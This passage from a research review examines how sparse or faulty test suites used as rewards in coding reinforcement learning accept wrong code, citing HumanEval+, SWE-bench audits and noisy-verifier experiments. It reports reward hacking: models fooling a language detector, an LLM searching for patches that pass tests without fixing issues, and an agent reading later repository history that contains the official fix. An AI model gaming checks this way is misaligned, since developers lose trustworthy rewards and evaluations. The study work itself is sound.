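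Next, EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares the outputs. Nobody has to write down expected answers, so creating hundreds of tests per task takes little work. The method depends on the reference being right, but Liu and colleagues found that 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%, were faulty. Ten had incorrect logic, five missed edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets, and none of HumanEval's own tests exposed the mistake. The researchers rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

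ColBench's reference functions are correct by definition, so if the model that wrote one made a mistake, that mistake becomes part of what the simulated user is supposed to want. An assistant that writes sensible code could then fail a test unless the user happens to describe the mistake.

The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, about 80 times as many as the original. Running them all is slow, so EvalPlus can also select a smaller suite. It repeatedly adds the most useful test until the smaller suite covers the same branches as the full one, detects the same artificial faults, and rejects the same wrong programs by other models. The smaller suite has about 16 tests per task, made up of the original tests and only six or seven new ones. The table gives the share of tasks that two models of the time solved on their first try under each suite.

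| Tests used | Tests per task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Plus tests chosen for branch coverage | 11 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Plus tests chosen to detect artificial faults | 11 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Plus tests chosen to reject other models' wrong programs | 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Plus tests chosen for all three | 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

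Sixteen well-chosen tests catch most of the incorrect programs that 764 tests catch. Tests chosen only for coverage barely help, which fits the CodeAssay result. By far the best way to choose tests was to use a collection of incorrect programs that other models had written.

ChatGPT wrote one of the incorrect functions that passed all of HumanEval's tests. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the common elements but then converted them to a set in its last line, and a Python set doesn't keep its elements in order. An EvalPlus test exposed the error by using [6, 8, 1] for both lists, for which the answer should be [1, 6, 8].

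Liu and colleagues graded 26 models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. With random sampling, the largest relative drops in score from HumanEval to HumanEval+ were 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. When each model gave only its most likely answer, the largest drop was 23.1%. All of these models are obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

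The wrong programs that the original tests accepted are more relevant to training. GPT-4 wrote one program for each of the 164 tasks. The extended tests reject 39 of them, and the original tests had accepted 20 of those 39. The original tests also accepted 16 of ChatGPT's 60 wrong programs and 8 of the 116 from StarCoder, a much weaker model. A weak model's programs tend to fail on almost any input. A stronger model usually gets the main logic right, so a larger share of its errors are in edge cases that a small test suite doesn't check.

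If that pattern holds more widely, a verifier with unchanged tests will accept a larger share of the model's incorrect code as the model improves, and Youden's J will fall. A test suite that gives a useful reward at the start of training could then become much less informative later. However, the evidence for this comes only from comparing different models on 164 tasks, not from measurements during training.

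ChatGPT's pass@100 score fell from 94.0% to 91.1%, so on about 3% of tasks, a hundred attempts typically included a program that passed the original tests but no correct program. Training with the original tests would usually reward only incorrect programs on those tasks.

The EvalPlus team later expanded the tests in the same way for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. According to EvalPlus' *Benchmarks* page, the number of tests grew 80-fold for HumanEval and 35-fold for MBPP. The team also left out some badly specified problems, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that 399 of 427 remained at that time.

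Researchers now use HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as standard benchmarks. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses both to evaluate a new training method. The conversational benchmark *CodeChat-Eval* (Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) begins ten-turn conversations with the underlying tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. But its simulated user asks only for changes of style, structure or method that preserve the function's behaviour, and so never reveals a new requirement.

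### What this implies for ten tests written by a model

In HumanEval and the unrepaired version of CodeAssay, suites of up to about ten tests accepted roughly half of the wrong programs that capable models wrote. ColBench's suites are about the same size, but a language model wrote them.

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), human experts reviewed model-written unit tests and judged 53.6% of them correct but incomplete. The researchers also graded a sample of programs with both the model's tests and tests written by experts. The verdicts agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Wrong programs passed mostly because the tests left part of the problem unchecked, and less often because the tests were mistaken. The sample included both programs that the model's tests had accepted and programs they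 had rejected, so the κ can't be converted directly into an error rate for a training run.

The tasks in HumanEval and CodeAssay are meant to state their requirements in full, so a wrong program there is usually a slip. In ColBench, a program may instead be wrong because the assistant made a natural guess about a requirement without asking, and tests based on the same assumption will accept it every time.

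On the other hand, many of the details ColBench leaves out are basic, such as how the input data is organized. Code written for the wrong format will crash on almost any test. This is probably a large part of why talking to the user helped Llama-3.1-8B so much.

The miss probability in ColBench therefore probably varies a lot between requirements. It may be close to zero for data formats and half or more for edge cases like the zeros in the ratings list.

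Researchers could measure this fairly easily. They could take the conversations that Zhou and colleagues recorded, generate new inputs as EvalPlus does, run the accepted programs on them, and count how many programs produce outputs that differ from the reference. Reading the conversations would then show whether the assistant never learned about a requirement or learned about it and still got it wrong.

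### Patches in real software projects

In larger coding tasks, an agent must change an existing project, and the tests have much more to check. The best-known set of these tasks, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 reported issues in Python projects. The reference solution for each issue is the patch that the project's developers merged, and the tests come from the same change.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited 49 of these tasks. A language model searched for patches that would pass the tests without properly solving the issue, and Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference to see whether they behaved differently. In the November 2026 version, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently when Claude Sonnet 4 did the searching. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The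 first version reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, which Rajan lowered to 22.4% after finding that three of the tasks had accepted only patches equivalent to the reference.

Both searches used the same tests, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% is entirely due to the searching model. These rates show what a determined search can find, and an ordinary assistant that is trying to fix the issue will submit such patches much less often. The sample is narrow, since all 49 tasks come from two projects.

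A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct, because an issue leaves many choices to the developer and another choice may be just as good. When Rajan counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the two rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. Zhang's false positives on MBPP likewise included both real bugs and artifacts of the tests.

Rajan's audit of training data bears more directly on what gets rewarded. The SWE-smith project had released 5,016 recorded attempts at coding tasks, which its developers used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward. Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference solution and ran 873 of the others, one per task. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue describes. A language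 model reviewed the patches in the 19.4% group and judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes.

A second model's review was stricter, and the rate is between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on how the two reviews are combined. No person labeled any of the cases. The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4% for 485 attempts in another public training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for 384 attempts in Nvidia's more recent Open-SWE-Traces.

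These figures are among the most relevant available because they describe code that developers collected for training, not code written to defeat a test. But they describe only finished patches. Rajan didn't train one model with the wrong fixes and another without them, so the audit can't show whether the 6.9% did any harm. A model might learn the errors, or the much larger number of correct examples might outweigh them.

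*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates, from an audit of attempts by frontier models on five benchmarks. For each attempt that had passed, a language model listed the task's requirements, looked for ones the code might violate, and wrote tests for them. A new test counted against the attempt only if the reference solution passed it and the attempt failed it. A second model then checked that the test covered something the task requires.

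Of 4,487 passing attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement that the task stated or clearly implied.

| Benchmark | Source of the tests | Passing attempts | Found wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers' own tests | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | Written for the benchmark | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Developers' tests, reviewed by people | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
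| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | Written for the benchmark | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE dominates the total, and without it the share falls to 18.6%. The figure for SWE-Marathon is very uncertain because it rests on 28 attempts at two tasks. Tests written for a benchmark were no better at catching wrong code here than developers' own tests, although DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon also set longer tasks with more requirements to miss.

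One case from SWE-bench Pro shows how much a test suite can leave out. The task was to make a music server track the image files for each album, and the instructions required a new database column to store them. The only graded test checked that the server collected the file names from a folder. GPT-5.6 Sol's code collected the names and passed, but it didn't create the column, so the server had nowhere to store them.

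Rajan also audited DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches by five leading models as wrong (0.9%), compared with the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues found. The two audits looked at different attempts and slightly different versions of the benchmark, but the main reason for the gap may be the standard of proof. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to the share that Yao and colleagues rejected. Rajan then counted a patch as wrong only if two models independently called it wrong and a stricter final review agreed.

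Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound. The 43.5% could be too high if the reviewing model accepted tests for details that don't matter. In both audits, a language model decided which differences were errors. On the evidence so far, the true share for DeepSWE could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

Audits of SWE-bench Pro disagree about which kind of error is more common. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks with the help of 23 software engineers, and repaired or removed 480 of them. The main defect was insufficient tests in 34 tasks, and in 141 it was a test that required something the instructions never stated, which produces false negatives. But *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, reports that lenient tests were the most common problem.

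The methods explain some of this. Dan and colleagues recorded one main defect per task, so a task with several problems is counted only once. One of their audits also started from failed attempts, which can expose a test that is too strict but not one that is too lenient. When Rajan searched 100 of the repaired tasks, 23 still had tests that accepted a wrong patch.

### Where a requirement from the conversation fits

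Yao and colleagues describe the gaps in a test suite with three sets of behaviour. The tests check some behaviour, the task requires more, and the reference solution shows more still. In a well-formed task, each set lies inside the next:

tested ⊆ required ⊆ shown by the reference

Accepted code can be wrong where the task requires something the tests don't check. The reference solution also makes incidental choices that the task doesn't require, such as the wording of an error message or rounding to two decimal places in the ratings function. A fair audit shouldn't reject a program for making different choices.

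The definition assumes a fixed written prompt, but in a conversation the required behaviour depends on what the user has said so far. After the shop's first request, skipping zeros is an incidental choice, because the reference does it but the user hasn't asked for it. It becomes a requirement when the user explains that a zero means a missing rating. The tests and the reference don't change, so if no test list contains a zero, code that counts zeros as ratings is now wrong but can still pass.

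Something similar happens by accident in ordinary benchmarks. One DeepSWE task concerns a text display that can scroll automatically to the newest entry. The instructions introduce a flag for whether the display is following the end of the text, but don't specify its value when automatic scrolling is off. It is false in the reference solution but true in all 30 of the passing attempts that Yao and colleagues examined. The official tests check the flag's starting value only with automatic scrolling on, when both readings give the same result. The agents had no user to ask, though one question would have resolved the ambiguity.

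Yao and colleagues treat this as a fault in the prompt and don't count the attempts as wrong. They call a requirement ambiguous if the prompt doesn't state it and more than half of the models with passing attempts usually skip it. By this definition, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks contain at least one.

Such a rule is reasonable when the agent can't ask questions, but it would give misleading results for a collaborative coding assistant. Models that don't ask will often miss a hidden requirement, and an audit that judged code by the first request alone would never count the plain average as wrong. If the audit judged code by the whole conversation instead, an assistant that asked about missing ratings and then failed to skip the zeros would be counted as wrong, while one that never asked would not, even though both delivered the same function.

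The usual repair for an unstated requirement is to add it to the instructions, which is how Dan and colleagues kept 119 of their 141 tasks. That wouldn't work in ColBench either, because it would remove the assistant's reason to ask questions. An audit of collaborative tasks would instead need a list of what the user wants, written before the conversation starts. The reference solution is the closest thing ColBench has to this list, but it doesn't show that the shop cares about the zeros and not the rounding.

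## Experiments that put known errors into the reward

An audit counts only the wrong programs that someone exposes. To find out how verifier errors affect training, several teams have deliberately corrupted the verdicts of a verifier they trust. They train the model on the corrupted reward and use the original verifier to measure how often the model is right.

The effect of reward errors depends heavily on whether they are random or systematic. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on the task or on some property of the answer, so it recurs, and a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. For example, ten tests that never use zero as an input will consistently pass code that fails only on zero, which is a systematic error. Most of the theory, however, is about random errors.

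### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Youden's J is the share of correct code a verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect code it accepts. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, the verdict carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, the verifier accepts a larger share of incorrect code than of correct code.

To see why J matters for training, let T be the share of correct code that the verifier accepts, F the share of incorrect code that it accepts, and c the share of the model's attempts at a task that are correct. Then

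average reward = c × T + (1 − c) × F

GRPO compares each attempt with this average. A correct attempt earns T on average and an incorrect one earns F, so

correct attempt: T − average reward = (1 − c) × (T − F) = (1 − c) × J

incorrect attempt: F − average reward = −c × (T − F) = −c × J

J is the share of correct code that a verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect code that it accepts. Random errors multiply the learning signal by J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct code and 30% of incorrect code, J is 0.6 and 60% of the signal remains.

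GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also depends on c. This changes little on a task that the model gets right half the time, where the same verifier leaves 61% of the signal, but only 38% remains on a task that the model gets right one time in ten. Random errors therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, where correct code is rare and identifying it matters most.

### Learning above zero, collapse below it

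Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a theory of how training unfolds. They treat the model's attempts at a task as a choice among a few recurring solutions and follow p, the share of attempts that are incorrect. With one correct and one incorrect solution, the theory gives

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × [p × (1 − p)]²

where η is proportional to the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other term on the right is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above 0, incorrect solutions die out eventually, however noisy the verifier. If J is 0, training has no direction, and if J is below 0, incorrect solutions take over. Errors above the threshold change the rate of learning but not its fate, hence the paper's title.

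The theory has two important exceptions. The first is a model that never writes a correct solution, because training then has nothing correct to reinforce. The second is training that penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, as many recipes do. With that penalty, training settles at a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions that depends on J, so errors in the reward lower the final result as well as slowing progress.

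To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem. They ran the tests, then randomly flipped verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first try. The table gives the averages over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

| J | Incorrect code accepted | Correct code rejected | Problems solved |
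|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The threshold is where the theory predicts, and a J just below 0 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The results are less informative about the long-term effect of the noise. All the noisy runs ended below the clean one, but the experiment stopped too early to tell whether they would have caught up.

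The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. For a problem that the model solves in 13% of its attempts, the average advantage of correct code over incorrect code in a group of eight works out at about 0.75 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.60 if they are all false positives. By the same calculation, the gap is larger with false positives once the model solves the problem in more than half of its attempts. The theory also predicts that late in training, incorrect solutions disappear faster when there are no false negatives. False positives are therefore probably more harmful only on hard tasks, which would include most of ColBench for a small model.

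### How much random error a model tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a high tolerance for one kind of random error. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and sometimes flipped the test results for a whole group of 16 rollouts at once. At flip rates up to 20%, the model's average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the result without flips, and at 30% it lost about 2 points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, as the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. The model's best scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%, where J is 0.

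Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage. If 20% of groups are flipped, four in five push the model in the right direction and one pushes it equally hard in the wrong direction, so on average 60% of the clean signal remains, which again equals J.

Flipping results separately for each rollout or test did more harm than flipping them for whole groups at the same rate. At 10%, flipping whole groups lowered the best score by less than 1 point, compared with 3.6 points for flipping each rollout's results independently and 4.6 for flipping individual test results. Each of the two larger figures comes from only two runs. A likely reason for the difference is that separate flips scramble the ranking of rollouts within a group. All of these settings shrink the expected difference in reward by the same factor, so J alone doesn't predict the outcome, even for random errors.

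A sparse test suite also applies the same mistake to every rollout in a group, but it repeats that mistake each time the problem comes up, so it may not belong in the milder class. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips on each pass, so a group that pushed the model the wrong way on one pass would usually push it the right way on the next. They say their random flips don't model persistent blind spots like a missing test.

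Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments on mathematics in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% with 40% of rewards flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicted slower learning rather than collapse.

Errors that stay the same throughout training do more harm than errors that vary. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written, then trained that same model. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. An earlier study had found a much smaller loss from wrong references, but Zhu and Kang showed that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right.

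Their setup resembles the ratings function in that it rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make, just as a plain average is the first thing an assistant is likely to write. But unlike a missing test, a wrong reference also penalises the right answer.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The most detailed experiments on systematic errors are in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly. The main models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, neither of which had been instruction-tuned. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier. Training lasted 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four attempts per question.

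In separate runs, they made the verifier

- flip a fixed share of its verdicts at random, on either correct or incorrect answers;
- reject correct answers written in a certain format, or in English;
- accept wrong answers that were close to the correct value; or
- accept any answer containing a certain word.

The table gives the share of 500 new questions that each trained model answered correctly on a single try.

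| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
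| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. At a J of 0.5, OLMo did clearly better with false positives than with false negatives, while Qwen did slightly worse, so the results don't support a general rule that false positives do more harm.

Systematic false negatives also led mainly to delay, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Similarly, if a hidden test for the ratings function required two decimal places, the assistant would probably learn to round.

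Systematic false positives did much more harm. With the "Certainly" error, the models improved but stopped well short of the clean result, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. With the "python" error, their performance collapsed. The outcomes differed because a model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum correctly, while one that writes "python" tends to produce a short program it cannot run and then make up the output.

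The researchers measure this link with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage of all outputs containing the trigger, calculated from a perfect verifier's scores. It is positive if those outputs are right more often than other attempts at the same questions, and negative if less often.

To see how well it predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before training. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

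| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, with the model repeating its instructions over and over instead of answering. A rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, because correct answers without it also earned rewards, and the phrase disappeared before the model came to rely on it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare.

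An error can also be harmless if the model has no initial tendency to write the output that triggers it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier never made that mistake and training went normally.

The plain average looks dangerous by this measure because it is common from the start and always wrong, which makes its conditional advantage negative. But the word errors made the verifier accept an answer regardless of its other faults, while a sparse test suite still requires most of the code to work. The reward for near-miss answers is more like a sparse test suite.

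### Rewards for answers that are almost right

In the near-miss runs, the verifier accepted a wrong answer if its relative error was below a threshold of 10% or 100%. Both thresholds led to a plateau. Qwen finished at 69.2% and 66.9%, respectively, and OLMo at 54.3% and 50.8%.

By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models still gave. Almost all rollouts then earned the same reward, so their advantages were close to zero and the models had little signal to learn from. Improving a nearly right answer to an exactly right one no longer earned any extra reward. The models didn't collapse, because getting close to the right answer is also progress towards getting it exactly right.

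The EvalPlus results hinted that a fixed set of tests might become less informative as a coding model improves. In these experiments, that happened within a single training run. The verifier's rule never changed, but J fell almost to 0 because the models' remaining errors were the ones the verifier accepted.

Near-miss rewards can also reduce the range of questions a model is able to answer. With 16 tries per question, OLMo found the correct answer at least once on 75.8% of questions before training, 70.4% after training with the 10% threshold, and 96.2% after clean training.

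Accepting fewer errors did not always help. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the correct value, or only below it, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the trained models were worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided reward appears to have taught them to overestimate or underestimate. Ranking these verifiers by their error rates before training would have put them in the wrong order.

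The instruction-tuned model did even worse. Its accuracy fell under near-miss rewards at every threshold except the smallest, 0.01%, where it plateaued. The researchers' explanation is that this model could already get close to the right answer, so it could earn the reward without improving. This result is worrying because coding assistants usually start from instruction-tuned models too, but it comes from one small model.

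### Why a high J can hide an untested requirement

Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that the verifier accepts all incorrect solutions at the same rate. A test suite that misses one requirement breaks this assumption, because it accepts code that fails only that requirement and may reject all other incorrect code.

Suppose an assistant's attempts at the ratings function are 20% correct, 30% plain averages and 50% programs with other bugs, and no test list contains a zero. The tests accept all the correct code and three eighths of the incorrect code, so J is 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63. That would be more than enough for learning if the tests' errors were random. But when only the correct function and the plain average are compared, J is 1 − 1 = 0, because the tests always accept both.

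Training should therefore remove the programs with other bugs and then stall. If the correct function and the plain average keep their relative shares, every program will end up passing, but only 40% will be correct, and the overall J will have fallen to 0. The near-miss runs followed the same course. This prediction is an inference from the reward rule, and none of these experiments tested it on code with a hidden requirement.

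The outcome could be worse than 40%. In Rad and colleagues' theory, when several solutions earn the same reward, the one most common at the start gradually replaces the others, because it appears in more rollouts and so gets more reinforcement. Here, that solution would be the plain average. But the theory treats each solution as a separate option, while a real model can apply what it learns from other tasks.

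### Where real test suites differ

The near-miss rule applied to every arithmetic question, whereas the gaps in a real test suite vary by task. The suites that catch the plain average may be enough to discourage it everywhere. A side experiment by Egashira and colleagues supports this. When the "python" error occurred on only 80% of the outputs that contained the word, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% training was close to normal. The near-miss plateaus also became milder as the error became less frequent.

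But those lapses were random, so the arithmetic models could not predict them, and the models never saw the same question twice. A missing test is tied to its task, so an assistant that sees the task many times could learn that the plain average passes there.

The arithmetic questions also contained everything needed for an exact answer, and none of these experiments included a user. In a conversation with a hidden requirement, the assistant has to ask before it can do better than a near miss, so correct code may be much rarer at the start of training, and near misses may displace it more easily.

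Another limitation of the coding experiments is that their "clean" verifiers were ordinary test suites. Any requirement that a problem's tests didn't cover went unchecked in the clean runs, the noisy runs and the final measurement. Comparing the runs therefore shows only the effect of the added errors. The three tests that come with each MBPP problem also have gaps, and Zhang trained models with and without them.

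## Experiments that train on real, sparse suites

Rajan's audit left open whether weak tests harm training. In July 2026 Zhang studied this on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Zhang used the tests with their existing gaps and added no other errors to the reward.

### The same 250 tasks under two test suites

Zhang trained each model on the same 250 MBPP tasks under two rewards, using GRPO with groups of eight rollouts. One reward used the original tests, which average 3.1 per task. The other replaced them with the extra tests from MBPP+, which average 105.4. The rest of the training was identical, including the 400 steps and the five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

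Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the main criteria before collecting the data. The sparse tests would count as harmless if they lowered the model's score by less than 1.5 percentage points on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. Zhang used the extra tests to grade every model on these tasks.

Qwen earned the reward on 58.8% of its rollouts under the original tests and on 50.4% under the extra tests, a difference of 8.37 points. On the held-out tasks, however, training with the extra tests raised the score by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang compared an upper bound of 0.75 points with the margin. The sparse tests therefore inflated the training score but caused no detectable loss of ability.

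But the margin is large compared with the gains from training. Under either reward, Qwen improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. The experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of the overall gain.

Zhang also tried to predict which tasks would reward suspect code. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang flagged the 77 tasks where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts on the flagged tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The other two models showed similar differences. About half of the rewarded rollouts that failed the extra tests came from just 18 of the 250 tasks.

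### Half of the suspected errors were not the model's fault

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones is only a suspected false positive, because the extra tests can be wrong too. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 such rollouts from the Qwen runs. Written rules defined what counted as the model's mistake, and a person approved the rules for each task. Under the final rules, 1,342 of the rollouts (47.57%) contained incorrect code.

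The figure was 68.84% under the first version of the rules, then fell to 59.91% and 47.57% as the audit turned up more cases where the extra tests were at fault. One task is to find the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference program for that task has a bug that makes it return 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa", and 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers of this kind. Another task is to check whether the brackets in an expression are balanced, and one extra test uses an empty string, although the task description doesn't specify how to treat one. On a third task, correct but slow programs ran out of time on very large inputs. Each new rule could only remove cases from the "really wrong" group, so the revisions could only lower the figure.

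The final figure is still uncertain because the cases cluster in a small number of tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. If every task counts equally, the average share of code that is actually wrong is about 81%, because a few tasks with faulty extra tests produced many of the cases. The audits of the other two models gave 45.37% for DeepSeek and 62.78% for Llama, though Llama's was the least thorough.

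These results mean that Zhang's main comparison was between a suite that produces false positives and one that produces false negatives. About 15% of the rewarded rollouts under the original tests were suspected false positives, and roughly half of those, or about 7% of all rewarded rollouts, were really wrong. The extra tests would have withheld those rewards, but they would also have withheld about as many from acceptable code.

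Zhang's totals give a rough estimate of each suite's quality. The original tests accepted about 9% of Qwen's wrong code, and the extra tests rejected about 8% of its acceptable code. If the suites made no other errors, Youden's J was about 0.9 for both. If the errors were random, the theory of Rad and colleagues would predict almost no gap between the two rewards, and Zhang found almost none.

### Selection or learned exploitation

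Sparse tests could affect training in two ways. The model might discover new ways to satisfy the tests without solving the task and use them more and more, which is learned exploitation. Or the tests might keep rewarding mistakes that the model already makes, which Zhang calls selection.

Either could have happened. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with any pass, depending on the model, every pass was a suspected false positive. The worst tasks were those where every program that passed before training had failed the extra tests. On these tasks, only 14.9% of the groups with both passing and failing rollouts contained a program that also passed the extra tests, compared with 98.8% on tasks with no suspected errors before training.

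Zhang argues that the evidence fits selection. If the model were learning to exploit the tests, suspected false positives should make up a growing share of the rewarded rollouts. For Qwen, the share did not clearly change (14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last), and for DeepSeek it fell slightly. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't converged on a single exploit. A search for signs of deliberate gaming found none.

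Learned exploitation can increase sharply during training, unlike anything in the MBPP runs. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained on repository tasks whose later version history, including the official fix, was still available. The share of rollouts with a command that accessed this later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

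To check whether the errors existed before training, Zhang took 11 tasks with a recurring wrong output and sampled new programs from the three untrained models. On 9 of the 11, this output was at least as common among the untrained models' suspected false positives as among the trained models'. Other ways of combining the models gave 7 or 10 tasks. The evidence is weakened by the audit, which attributed most or all of the failures on at least five of the 11 tasks to the extra tests. If a failing program is correct but slow, finding that untrained models write it too reveals little about where real bugs come from.

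Exploitation might also need more than 400 steps to develop, so Zhang trained DeepSeek and Llama again for 800 steps, with three seeds for each reward. The preregistered sign of growing exploitation was a rise in the share of groups whose passes were all suspected false positives. None of the 12 runs showed a clear rise, while the share of rollouts that really passed kept growing. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, since the experiment could probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

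Even 800 steps gave the models little chance to learn which tasks had weak tests. Zhang's totals imply that a 400-step run visited each task only about three times, with eight attempts per visit, and an 800-step run about six times. The continuation reused the same 250 tasks. A long training run by a large developer could give a model many more chances to find gaps in the tests.

The held-out results also give weak evidence that training with the original tests does harm. On 47 held-out MBPP tasks where Qwen's errors tended to pass the original tests, training with the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher and was ahead for all five seeds. On the other 81 MBPP tasks there was almost no difference. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the 1.60-point gap, and for DeepSeek the original tests were ahead by 1.39 points. Llama's result favored the extra tests but was inconclusive. Zhang chose this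 comparison after seeing the data and treats it as exploratory.

### Experiments in which better tests helped

Other teams have found larger benefits from better tests. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) created new tests for programming-contest problems. A language model wrote programs that generated ordinary and extreme inputs, and the team kept an input only if two known solutions gave the same output for it.

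They then trained Qwen3-4B on 3,000 problems with the existing tests and on 3,000 with the new ones. Both rewards used 16 tests per problem, so the comparison is about the quality of the tests, not their number. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems that the model solved on its first try after 65 training steps.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 66.9% | 21.5% | 54.1% |
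| Existing tests | 98.5% | 69.7% | 26.0% | 57.3% |
| New tests | 98.6% | 72.3% | 27.5% | 59.1% |

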